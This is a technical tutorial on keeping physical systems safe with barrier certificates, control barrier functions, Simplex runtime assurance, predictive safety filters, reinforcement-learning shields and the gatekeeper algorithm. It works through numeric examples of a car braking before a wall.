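Nagumo's condition restricts a car only at the edge of its safe set, whereas a *barrier function* measures the margin everywhere. Its value is non-negative for states in the safe set and negative for states outside it, and engineers can use its rate of change to show that the system cannot cross the boundary. They first used such functions to prove that a finished system was safe, and later to correct a controller's actions while the system was running.

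### Barrier certificates

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a way to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state without calculating any of its trajectories. The proof needs a function $B$ of the state, called a *barrier certificate*, with the opposite sign to the barrier functions above:

$$B \leq 0 \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad B > 0 \text{ at every unsafe state}, \qquad \dot{B} \leq 0 \text{ wherever } B = 0$$

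Here $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. The system can reach an unsafe state only if $B$ rises above zero, which the last condition is meant to prevent. The argument has the same structure as a proof by inductive invariant, with "$B$ is at most zero" as the invariant.

Suppose a car heading towards a wall brakes at 5 metres per second each second until it stops. Let $B = v^2/10 - d$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ is its distance from the wall, so $B$ is the distance the car needs to stop minus the distance it has. While the car brakes, both distances shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. If the car starts 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, $B$ is −10 at the start and still −10 when the car stops 10 metres short. Every state beyond the wall has a positive $B$, so the car can't get there.

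As written, the last condition has a gap. Suppose a point moves along a line at a constant speed of 1, starting at −1, and every position from 1 onwards is unsafe. The function $B = x^3$ meets all the conditions, because its rate of change, $3x^2$, is zero when $B$ is zero. The point still reaches 1 after two seconds. Requiring the slope of $B$ to be nonzero at the boundary closes the gap. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, add this requirement to their main theorem and note that an earlier version left it out, although the proof relied on it. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version, which rules out $x^3$ by requiring $\dot{B}$ to be zero or less everywhere.

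A computer can search for a certificate if polynomials describe the system and its sets. It writes $B$ as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and looks for values that turn each condition into a sum of squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the condition holds at every state. For example, $x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ is never negative because it equals $(x-y)^2 + y^2$.

Prajna and Jadbabaie tried this on a system whose starting region contained an unstable equilibrium, near which the state can linger arbitrarily long. Calculating the reachable states over a finite time could not settle exactly whether the system was safe, but a fourth-degree polynomial did. In another example, the controller switches on and off. The first search proved safety only for disturbances of up to 0.005. Two more rounds, each building on the last, raised the limit to 0.625 and then to the target of 1.

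They warn that certificates are generally hard to construct and that even checking a proposed one is hard. A failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since there may be a certificate more complicated than the ones the computer tried.

### Letting the margin shrink

A certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. A *control barrier function* also determines which inputs are acceptable at each moment, so engineers can use it with an unverified controller.

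The obvious rule would be that the margin $h$ must never shrink, and Ames and colleagues trace a version of it to 2007. It is much too strict. With $h = d - v^2/10$, it would make the car brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. In a series of papers that began in 2014, Ames and his co-authors relaxed the rule. In its simplest form, it now reads

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

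where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by up to 20 metres per second, but a margin of 1 metre may shrink by only 1 metre per second. A margin that obeys the rule is always at least $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it.

The function $h$ is a control barrier function if some available input satisfies the rule at every state. For the car, $h$ changes at the rate $-v - vu/5$, where $u$ is the acceleration. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule becomes

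$$u \leq 5\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

for a car moving towards the wall. Because $h$ is never negative in the safe set, the right-hand side never falls below −5, and the brakes can always do what the rule requires.

### The filter at work

A *safety filter* passes a proposed action if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. With a control barrier function, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

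$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the input that the driver or main controller proposes, and $u^*$ is the acceptable input closest to it. Finding $u^*$ means solving a *quadratic program*, which here minimises a squared difference subject to linear conditions. Computers solve such problems very quickly. The condition is linear in $u$ for the many machines whose forces and torques enter their equations of motion linearly.

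The car has only one input, so the filter takes the lower of the driver's acceleration and the limit. At 20 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to wall (m) | Margin $h$ (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

If a driver tries to hold 20 metres per second all the way to the wall, the filter doesn't intervene until the car is 60 metres away. One second later the car is about 41 metres away and the filter is braking at 3 m/s². After three seconds the car is 12 metres away, still moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 4.5 m/s². It then approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it.

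A larger $\gamma$ delays the intervention. For the same driver, the filter intervenes at 80 metres with $\gamma$ at 0.5, and at 45 metres with $\gamma$ at 4. All of these cars are safe in the model, but in practice a late intervention is harsher and leaves less room for error.

Ames and colleagues prove that if any controller can keep a system in a bounded set with a smooth enough boundary, then $h$ satisfies a rule of this kind, possibly with another increasing function of $h$ in place of $\gamma h$. Some choices of $\gamma$ still make the filter act earlier than necessary. At 50 metres the filter with $\gamma = 1$ already brakes, although the car could safely hold its speed for another half second. The filter also minimises the change to the driver's input only at each moment, which may not minimise the total change over the trip.

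The rule can also bring the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of its safe set, because $h$ is negative there and the rule requires $h$ to rise. This works only if the actuators have enough spare capacity to make the correction. At 35 metres and 20 metres per second, the car would have to brake at 6.25 m/s², which is more than it can achieve.

### When the control does not appear

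Someone who knows only that the car must not hit the wall might choose $h = d$. The rate of change of $h$ is then $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration. The pedals change the speed first and the distance only later, so the driver can't use them to affect whether the rule holds at that instant.

*High-order* barrier functions deal with this delay by applying the rule more than once. Ames and colleagues describe a type called exponential barrier functions. For the car, it defines a second quantity and requires that this quantity obey a rule of its own:

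$$\nu = \frac{dh}{dt} + p_1 h, \qquad \frac{d\nu}{dt} \geq -p_2\,\nu$$

If $\nu$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, which means that $h$ obeys the original rule with $p_1$ in place of $\gamma$. The acceleration does appear in the rate of change of $\nu$. With both gains, $p_1$ and $p_2$, set to 1, the limit on the car is

$$u \leq d - 2v$$

When the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, the filter requires braking at 20 m/s², four times what the brakes can supply. This state passes the filter's test because $\nu = d - v$ is exactly zero, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, so a crash is already inevitable.

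A driver who approaches at a steady 20 metres per second would get into trouble too. At 40 metres, only immediate full braking could prevent a crash, but the filter is just starting to act and requires no braking yet. The required braking then increases and exceeds the brakes' limit about a third of a second later, when the car has 33 metres left and needs 36 to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at more than 5 metres per second.

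*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers can *clamp* any control law by limiting its output to the range the actuators allow. Clamping here would replace the impossible demand with full braking, but it would also violate the barrier condition, so the proof of safety would no longer hold.

Lower gains help up to a point. With both at 0.5, a car arriving at 20 metres per second never has to brake harder than about 3.7 m/s², but the filter starts to act at 80 metres, twice the distance the car needs. At 30 metres per second the car would have to brake at up to about 5.5 m/s², which is again more than its brakes can deliver. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the distance at which this rule starts to act grows only in proportion to speed. The function $d - v^2/10$ works because it accounts for the car's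 maximum braking.

High-order barriers are more useful where the actuators are strong enough for the job. Ames and colleagues report a simulation of a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres means a fall. A barrier can't directly enforce the requirement that the foot land on the stone, because it applies only to the end of the step. The designers therefore required the foot to stay inside one circle and outside another along its whole path, and drew the circles so that every permitted path ends on the stone.

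### Early experiments

The first application was adaptive cruise control, which holds the driver's set speed unless a slower car is in the way. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) simulated a car travelling at 18 metres per second, with a set speed of 22, behind a car travelling at 10. The following car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. Their quadratic program enforced this gap as a strict condition but could relax the set speed.

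The simulated car kept its distance, but it braked and accelerated beyond typical comfort limits because the program placed no limit on the force at the wheels. The gap rule can require a car doing 22 metres per second, at exactly the minimum gap behind a car doing 10, to brake at 6.7 m/s². The team then derived a new barrier function that takes the braking limit into account. Everywhere in its safe set, some input satisfies both the barrier condition and the force limits.

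A later experiment used a rebuilt Segway, which falls over unless its motors keep balancing it. According to the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues, the machine had to stay within 15 degrees of upright using at most 15 volts in either direction. Barriers based only on the angle would not have accounted for the voltage limit, so the engineers computed a safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points and used a polynomial fitted to that set as $h$. A small onboard computer solved each quadratic program in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

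The team commanded the Segway to lean past its 15-degree limit, and it stayed within the limit only when the filter was on. When kicked, it stayed upright with the filter on and fell without it. These demonstrations were too few to measure reliability. The proof also doesn't strictly cover the fitted polynomial, which only approximates the computed safe set.

The survey also describes six small robots that had to monitor an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last. Each had a barrier function equal to the energy in its battery, minus a reserve, minus the energy it needed to reach a charging station. This has the same form as the car's margin, in which the braking distance is what the car needs to get to safety.

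### Is finding $h$ any easier than finding the safe set?

A valid $h$ has to describe a set that the controller can keep the system in. Finding such an $h$ is the hard part, and critics can fairly object that the method assumes it is already done. The Segway team found one with a grid, which works only for systems with a few variables. A sum-of-squares search can handle more variables, but only for systems that polynomials describe or approximate well.

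A third option starts from one manoeuvre that the engineer already trusts, such as braking hard or swerving. Ames and colleagues define $h$ at each state as the smallest margin that the system would have if it carried out that manoeuvre from there:

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \geq 0} \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the margin, such as the distance to the wall, and $\phi_\beta(\tau, x)$ is the state after the system has followed manoeuvre $\beta$ for a time $\tau$. For the car, full braking gives exactly $d - v^2/10$. Gentler braking, at 4 m/s², gives $d - v^2/8$, which is also valid but more cautious. The engineer therefore doesn't have to find the best manoeuvre, because a poor one still keeps the system safe, although it restricts the system more than necessary.

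If no formula exists, a computer must still simulate the manoeuvre and work out how the result changes with every state variable, which takes a lot of computation in large systems. The manoeuvre must also end somewhere the system can stay. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) calls the search for a suitable manoeuvre and resting set the main challenge of a closely related method, and proposes a way to construct them for vehicles with limited inputs.

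Learning can extend barrier functions to systems with more variables. Derajić replaces the grid with a search through sequences of extreme inputs, such as full braking or full left lock. This is enough because, in the systems he considers, some extreme input is always at least as good as anything in between. Networks trained on the results produced barrier functions for systems with up to 13 variables, but he calls them "candidates" because nobody has proved that they satisfy the condition everywhere.

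So the objection is largely right that finding $h$ takes a lot of work. But once somebody has a safe set, a barrier function makes it easy to use.

### When the conditions conflict

Most machines have to obey several rules at once. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, so the filter must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. A loaded truck is close behind, and a second barrier function, for the gap to the truck, limits braking to 2 m/s². No input meets both conditions, although each can be met alone. The quadratic program is then *infeasible* (it has no solution), and the filter has no command to send to the brakes.

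A controller that can keep a system inside either of two sets may not be able to keep it inside their overlap. Designing one barrier function for the wall and another for the truck therefore does not show that the car can satisfy both at once. The Segway team avoided this problem by computing one safe set that included all the limits.

Some combinations never conflict. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves this for upper and lower bounds on a system's outputs. Suppose a heated room must stay between 18 and 22 degrees, is now at 21, and the gain is 1 per hour. Its temperature may then fall by at most 3 degrees an hour and rise by at most 1. Some rate always satisfies both limits, because the difference between them equals the gain times the width of the permitted range. But the proof assumes inputs of unlimited size. When the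 room is at 18 degrees on a very cold night, a weak heater may not be able to stop it from cooling.

Limits on the inputs are therefore the harder problem, and researchers were still working on it in 2026. In *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026) studied a class of linear systems in which the filter adjusts the target that the controller follows and leaves the controller unchanged. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the filter to have a solution at every state of a chosen operating range while respecting the limits on inputs and outputs. A designer can use these conditions to find conflicts before the machine runs. Their procedure first searches for settings that avoid a conflict and, if there are none, loosens the input limit. This works if the limit was chosen for comfort or to reduce wear. If the limit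 is the strength of the brakes, the designer has to shrink the operating range or fit stronger brakes.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) treats the input as part of the state. In a car, the filter would then choose how quickly the braking force changes, and the force would have a barrier function, as the distance does. This puts the limits on force and distance into one quadratic program. The two barrier conditions can still conflict, so the designer must separately show that the program has a solution.

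Another option is to let the filter violate the barrier condition by a small amount, called *slack*, and to penalise the slack. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) shows that a heavier penalty can't always remove the slack. If the robots are standing still slightly too close together, no input can change the distance between them at that instant, so the condition fails however large the penalty is.

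The paper's solution is to work out the largest slack that the robots could ever need, $\delta_m$, and plan for it. If the barrier condition fails by at most $\delta_m$, then $h$ can't fall below $-\delta_m/\gamma$. The designer sets the separation $d_0$ that the barrier aims for far enough above the true minimum $\tilde{d}$ to absorb this:

$$d_0^2 - \tilde{d}^2 \geq \frac{\delta_m}{\gamma}$$

For example, if robots must never come within 4 metres of each other and the barrier aims for 5, the left-hand side is 9. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter's slack can reach 9 without the robots coming within 4 metres of each other.

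### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is 10 metres east of the robot, and a long north-south wall stands 5 metres ahead. The robot slows as it nears the wall and then stops, because its controller commands only eastward motion and the filter removes it. If someone pushes the robot a metre north, the controller commands motion slightly south of east. The filter removes the eastward part, and the remaining southward motion takes the robot back to where it was stuck.

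Engineers call this a *deadlock* or an undesired equilibrium. The filter is working correctly when this happens, because the barrier condition concerns only safety, and the filter gives up progress when the two conflict. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) found that these resting points can be stable, meaning the system returns to them after a small push.

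Whether the robot gets stuck depends partly on the obstacle's shape. If the wall were a round pillar, the robot would get stuck only by meeting it exactly head-on, and the slightest push would send it sliding around the side. But a filter can create undesired resting points even without awkward obstacles. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives an example with two such points, in which the robot can move in any direction on a plane and the safe region has no dents or holes.

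*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to solve the problem. One made the resting points unstable by rotating the function that guides the robot to its goal, but the robot could oscillate and wasn't guaranteed to arrive. Another eliminated undesired resting points in the interior of the safe set but not those on its boundary, which are harder to remove. More recent work uses controllers that switch between modes. With such a controller, a robot at the wall could choose to go around the northern end and keep to that choice until it is past. This requires adding a history variable to the state to record which way the robot chose.

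The problem grows with the number of barriers. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows when several barriers together produce undesired resting points on the boundary. It also describes a method that predicts how long a robot will be stuck and adjusts the barrier's settings during the run to shorten that time. For several robots whose paths conflict, *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* gives conditions that guarantee they won't deadlock, though robots that don't meet these conditions may still avoid it.

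### Between two samples

The proofs above assume that the filter corrects the input continuously, but a computer does so at intervals and holds the input constant in between. Suppose the car's filter acts once every 1.5 seconds. At 60 metres from the wall, it allows the driver to hold 20 metres per second. By the next check, the car is 30 metres away and needs 40 to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall, even though the filter applied the rule correctly both times.

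Real filters run much faster. Ames and colleagues report that related quadratic programs ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale-model cars. At 200 checks a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 centimetres between checks, so a small extra margin may be enough. Faster checks alone don't restore the proof, because the car could still start an interval at the edge of its safe set.

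A designer can keep the system safe between checks by testing the end of each interval as well as its start. The filter predicts the car's state at the next check if it holds the proposed input, and accepts the input only if that state is also in the safe set. For a car approaching a wall, the margin can only shrink or stay level, so if the end of the interval is safe, the whole interval is safe. Even the slow filter would then work. At 60 metres it would brake at about 1.5 m/s², and at the next check the car would have just enough room to stop.

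Other systems can leave the safe set and return between checks, so the designer must also bound what happens within the interval. The calculation is harder with several machines, because the input each one chooses affects the others until the next sample. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) studies this case, with limits on every machine's input.

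## How can a controller that cannot be verified be kept safe while it runs?

Some controllers can't be verified before they run. A neural network may be too complex to analyse, and nobody can prove in advance what a person will do. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

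*Runtime assurance* is the general name for designs that monitor an unverified controller while it runs and override it before the system leaves its safe set. A filter with a barrier function is one such design, but the oldest ones switch to another controller.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The *Simplex architecture* began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better process. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control software had shut the process down.

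The usual protection against computer failures was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. This doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the good one.

Simplex combines two controllers. The main controller performs well but is unverified, while the backup is simple and verified. A monitor watches the system, and a switch gives control to the backup when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on Sha's 2001 article about this design, describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

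Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, but have not verified a much faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any items. When it finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to test whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The result is always correct, and it usually comes quickly if the fast program works well.

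Physical machines are harder, because nobody can check all the consequences of a command the way they can check that a list is sorted. Sha instead checks only whether the backup controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the main controller's command is allowed, even if it is a poor one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. He says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

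### When to switch

The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed, so the latest safe moment depends on what the backup can do. For the car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, a backup that brakes fully needs 40 metres to stop, so it must take over at least that far from the wall. A backup that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues give the rule for a system that moves in steps. Let $S_b$ be a safe set in which the backup controller can keep the system, $u_{\text{des}}$ the main controller's command and $u_b$ the backup's. The switch then chooses

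$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in S_b \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor predicts the next state and accepts the main controller's command only if that state is in $S_b$. If it isn't, the backup takes over from the current state, which is still in $S_b$. Either way the next state is in $S_b$, so "the state is in $S_b$" is an inductive invariant, and the system never leaves $S_b$ whatever the main controller does.

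If the monitor checks ten times a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between checks. At 42 metres, the driver may hold that speed, because the car will be 40 metres away at the next check. At 40 metres, holding that speed would leave 38, so the backup brakes.

Engineers can describe $S_b$ by a formula, such as $d \geq v^2/10$, or have the monitor simulate the backup from the predicted state. The simulation can stop once the car has parked without violating the constraints, since a parked car stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such safe resting states a *backup set*. A small backup set is usually easy to find, and simulation lets the monitor also accept any state from which the backup can safely reach that set.

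### What has to be verified

Nobody has to verify the main controller, and engineers can replace it without repeating the safety proof. They do have to verify the monitor, the switch and, in the standard design, the backup controller. Sha lists three requirements for these parts:

- Faults in the main controller must not corrupt them.
- The backup must run on time, even if the main controller is using all the computing power it can get.
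- The backup must still work under every fault that the designers have assumed could happen.

Even the backup controller does not need to be verified if the monitor simulates each plan it produces. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system can store the last plan that passed and follow it if the backup fails to find another. Designers must then verify the simulation, the stored plan and whatever keeps the system in its backup set once it arrives.

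The monitor also needs checking, but a second monitor would need a third, and so on. Supporters of Simplex reply that simple switching logic and a few planned manoeuvres are much easier to verify than the main controller. That is a good reason to keep them simple, but the extra parts can also fail and give attackers more targets. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job or engineers can verify the main one exhaustively.

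Aviation has a standard for this approach, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), guided developers on how to show an aviation authority that runtime assurance kept a drone's flight acceptably safe. The edition ASTM lists as active, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft in its title. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage, and it covers functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products.

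Hobbs and colleagues describe the first edition of the standard as based on Simplex and the revision as allowing other kinds of filter. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), who include people from Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasons for the revision. A developer who follows the standard must still persuade the aviation authority that a particular aircraft is safe.

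### Switching or filtering

A Simplex switch either leaves the controller alone or overrides it completely. If a driver tries to hold 20 metres per second, the switch does nothing until the car is 40 metres from the wall, then applies the brakes fully. *Continuous filtering* with a barrier function starts earlier and makes smaller corrections, beginning at 60 metres for the same car with $\gamma = 1$.

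Hobbs and colleagues compared switches with continuous filters on a simulated vehicle whose main controller kept commanding full acceleration towards an obstacle. They tested each design with a formula for the safe set and then with a simulated backup. The formula and the simulation gave similar results. The continuous filters were slightly more cautious than the switches because the barrier condition also acts inside the safe set. For a system this simple, the choice between a formula and a simulation depends mostly on which is easier to obtain.

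### Planning a safe continuation at every step

A *predictive safety filter* looks for a complete safe plan each time the main controller issues a command. As Milios and colleagues describe it, the filter chooses a sequence of inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ by solving

$$\min \|u_{\text{des}} - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_N \in X_f$$

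The filter plans a sequence of inputs, keeping the first as close as possible to the desired input. The plan must follow the system's dynamics, stay within the limits on states and inputs, and end in a terminal set $X_f$ where a known controller can keep the system safe. The system carries out only the first input, and then the filter plans again.

Suppose the car's filter plans five steps of one second each, and the car must end up parked. The car is 70 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and the driver wants to hold that speed. The filter finds a plan that holds speed for one second and then brakes fully for four, leaving the car 10 metres from the wall, so it lets the driver's command through.

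One second later, the car is 50 metres away. If it holds its speed for another second, only 30 metres will remain, so no safe plan can start by holding speed. The gentlest first step that works is to brake at 2.5 m/s². The car then brakes at 5, 5, 5 and 2.5 m/s² in the following seconds and stops just at the wall.

The filter will also have a solution at the next step, because it can take the remaining four seconds of the old plan and add one second of standing still. This holds for any system if the first plan exists, the model is right and the terminal set is safe. By contrast, a filter with several barrier functions can reach a point where no input is acceptable.

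The filter needs more computation because it must solve a larger problem at every step. For complicated systems, the solver may be slow or may fail to find a plan even when one exists. A designer can again store the last good plan and use it when the solver fails.

Milios and colleagues add a condition that makes the system settle as well as stay safe. The filter gives each plan a score, which is higher the further the plan takes the system from its target. It accepts only plans that score below a limit, and after each step it lowers the limit by at least a set share of that step's score. With this condition, a car that weaves within its lane moves towards the centre line. If the limit fell too fast, no plan would meet it. They think safety alone is enough for some jobs, such as collecting data to tune a controller.

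### Shields for learning programs

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Trying actions at random can be dangerous. A *shield* blocks actions that could lead the program to break a rule, which engineers write in formal logic.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* describes the original form of a shield, which keeps the program within a verified boundary. To compute that boundary, engineers need a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety but is small enough to analyse exactly.

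The small grid model of a car and a wall can illustrate the shield. The speed ranges from 0 to 4 cells per step, and elimination has already found the smallest safe distance for each speed, including 3 cells at speed 3 and 6 at speed 4. Suppose the car is 6 cells away at speed 3. If it speeds up, it will be 2 cells away at speed 4, which is less than the required 6, so the shield blocks that action. If it keeps its speed, it will be 3 cells away, the smallest safe distance at speed 3. Slowing down is also safe, so the learning program may choose either of these two actions. An engineer can store the allowed actions for every state in a table.

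Shields can also enforce rules about order if the model includes a history variable, such as "purged" for the furnace.

No such table is possible for most video games or for a robot in an unfamiliar building. The Atari paper uses a learned model of the game to simulate many possible futures. If too many of them contain a violation, a second program trained to avoid violations takes over.

The rule here is bounded safety with a probability attached: the next $n$ states must all be safe with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. To estimate this probability to within an error $e$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, the paper shows that it is enough to imagine

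$$m \geq \frac{1}{2e^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. The shield must also allow for the error, so it accepts a state only if the estimate is at least $1 - \varepsilon + e$. Suppose the rule allows a 5% risk. An estimate with an error of 10 percentage points could never pass, because it would have to reach 105%. With an error of 5 points and $\delta = 0.05$, this cautious formula calls for 738 imagined futures, all of them safe. It also assumes that the imagined futures follow the game's true dynamics, which a learned model only approximates.

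Like any planner with a short look-ahead, the shield can miss dangers that lie further ahead, which the paper illustrates with a robot on a conveyor belt leading to a pool of acid. The paper proposes adding a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the violations that would occur after the imagined future ends. The critic serves the same purpose as a terminal set, but its estimate comes without a proof. In preliminary tests on a few Atari games, the shield reduced violations.

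| Design | What engineers must supply | What the computer does at each step | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | a backup controller and the states it can save, or a simulation | checks the predicted next state | replaces the command completely |
| Continuous filtering | a valid barrier function | solves a small quadratic program | corrects the command gradually |
| Predictive safety filter | a model and a terminal set | searches for a complete safe plan | changes the next command as little as possible |
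| Shield | a small model and a logical rule | looks up the permitted actions | blocks the action |

### Gatekeeper

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* describes an algorithm that combines switching with planning. Gatekeeper sits between a planner, which decides where a vehicle should go, and the controller that follows the plan. Each time it runs, it does the following:

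1. It takes the planner's trajectory, which may be unsafe.
2. It chooses a switch time and builds a candidate trajectory, which follows the planner until then and a backup trajectory afterwards.
3. It checks that the whole candidate satisfies the constraints until the vehicle reaches its backup set.
4. If the candidate passes, the vehicle commits to it. Otherwise, the vehicle keeps following the trajectory to which it last committed.

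Suppose the car's planner always proposes holding 20 metres per second for one more second, and the backup is full braking. At 70 metres, the candidate holds speed for a second, leaving 50 metres, and then brakes to a stop in 40, so Gatekeeper accepts it. The check covers only five seconds, one at constant speed and four of braking, but it guarantees safety from then on because the car ends up stopped.

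At 55 metres, the same plan would leave only 35 metres for braking, so gatekeeper rejects it and the car keeps following the last committed trajectory. If gatekeeper runs every quarter of a second, that trajectory was committed at 60 metres, and it has the car hold its speed until 40 metres and then brake. So the car continues at 20 metres per second for another three-quarters of a second after the rejection. This is safe because gatekeeper checked the entire path before the car committed to it. The car stops exactly at the wall, so a real design would also include a margin.

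The full algorithm tries different switch times and picks the valid candidate with the lowest cost. At 55 metres, it would find that the car can hold speed for three-quarters of a second, as it is already committed to doing. Because the search varies only one number, the switch time, it is much easier than searching over every possible trajectory.

The paper also limits how much performance the vehicle can lose. Let $L$ be the cost per second of departing from the planner's trajectory. The candidate has no such cost before the switch time $t_s$, because it follows the planner exactly. The best possible trajectory can't cost less than zero. Its advantage over the candidate is therefore at most

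$$\int_{t_s}^{t_k + T_H} L \, dt$$

where $t_k$ is the present time and $T_H$ the length of the plan. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall, the planner wants to hold speed for two seconds, and the cost is the time spent off the plan. Gatekeeper must switch after one second, so the bound is one second. Here, no safe trajectory could follow the plan for longer, so the true loss is zero. The bound can be loose, but a computer can calculate it during the trip and warn an operator when the backup is costing too much.

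The paper tests gatekeeper on three simulated aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones where a weapon could hit them. The aircraft can't fly slower than 80% of their top speed, so they can't stop. The leader has a safe path that a planner computed beforehand, and the followers try to stay beside it. Their backup is to join the leader's path and follow it.

Of the three methods tested, only gatekeeper kept the aircraft out of every zone.

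| Method | Computing time for the whole flight | Entered a forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 3.61 s | no |
| Barrier-function filter | 9.49 s | yes |
| Trajectory optimisation | 302.65 s | yes |

Gatekeeper kept the aircraft about as close to the desired formation as trajectory optimisation did. The barrier-function filter kept them less close because it slowed them down. It also pushed the leader off its safe path, because that path approached some zones faster than the barrier condition allowed.

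The comparison favours gatekeeper in some ways. According to the paper, the functions in the barrier filter may not be valid control barrier functions for these aircraft, and if they aren't, the filter offers no guarantee. Gatekeeper's 3.61 seconds also evidently exclude the roughly 13 seconds it took to plan the leader's path. The simulation ignored wind and collisions between the aircraft. Once the leader's path ends, the followers' safety depends on whether they can remain where it ended.

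### The cost of caution

A system that relies on a single backup manoeuvre, such as one using a barrier function built on that manoeuvre, is more restricted than it needs to be. Engineers can give it more freedom by adding backups and letting it wait to intervene until only one still works, but the backups can conflict. Suppose an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground by leaving the area. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this would take far more resources.

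The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid trapping somebody. An aircraft that swerves for no reason may ruin a mission, and the swerve may itself be dangerous. Some backup manoeuvres are safe only in certain conditions. For example, a robot that is physically attached to another could damage both by pulling away suddenly, so the monitor needs its own interlock to block the backup while the robots are connected.

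### Chatter and delay

A switch can also *chatter*, passing control back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and brakes fully if holding the current speed for another half second would leave too little room to stop. If a driver keeps trying to hold speed, the brakes come on at 48 metres and stay on for 0.8 seconds, until the car is slow enough to pass the test. The driver then has control for a tenth of a second before the brakes come on again for 0.7 seconds. Every decision is correct, but the ride is unpleasant and the brakes wear out sooner.

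One remedy is a *latch*, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds. If the brakes stay on until the car stops, the ride is smooth, but the car ends up 8 metres from the wall, which may be farther away than the driver wanted. Other remedies are to blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary or to use a continuous filter.

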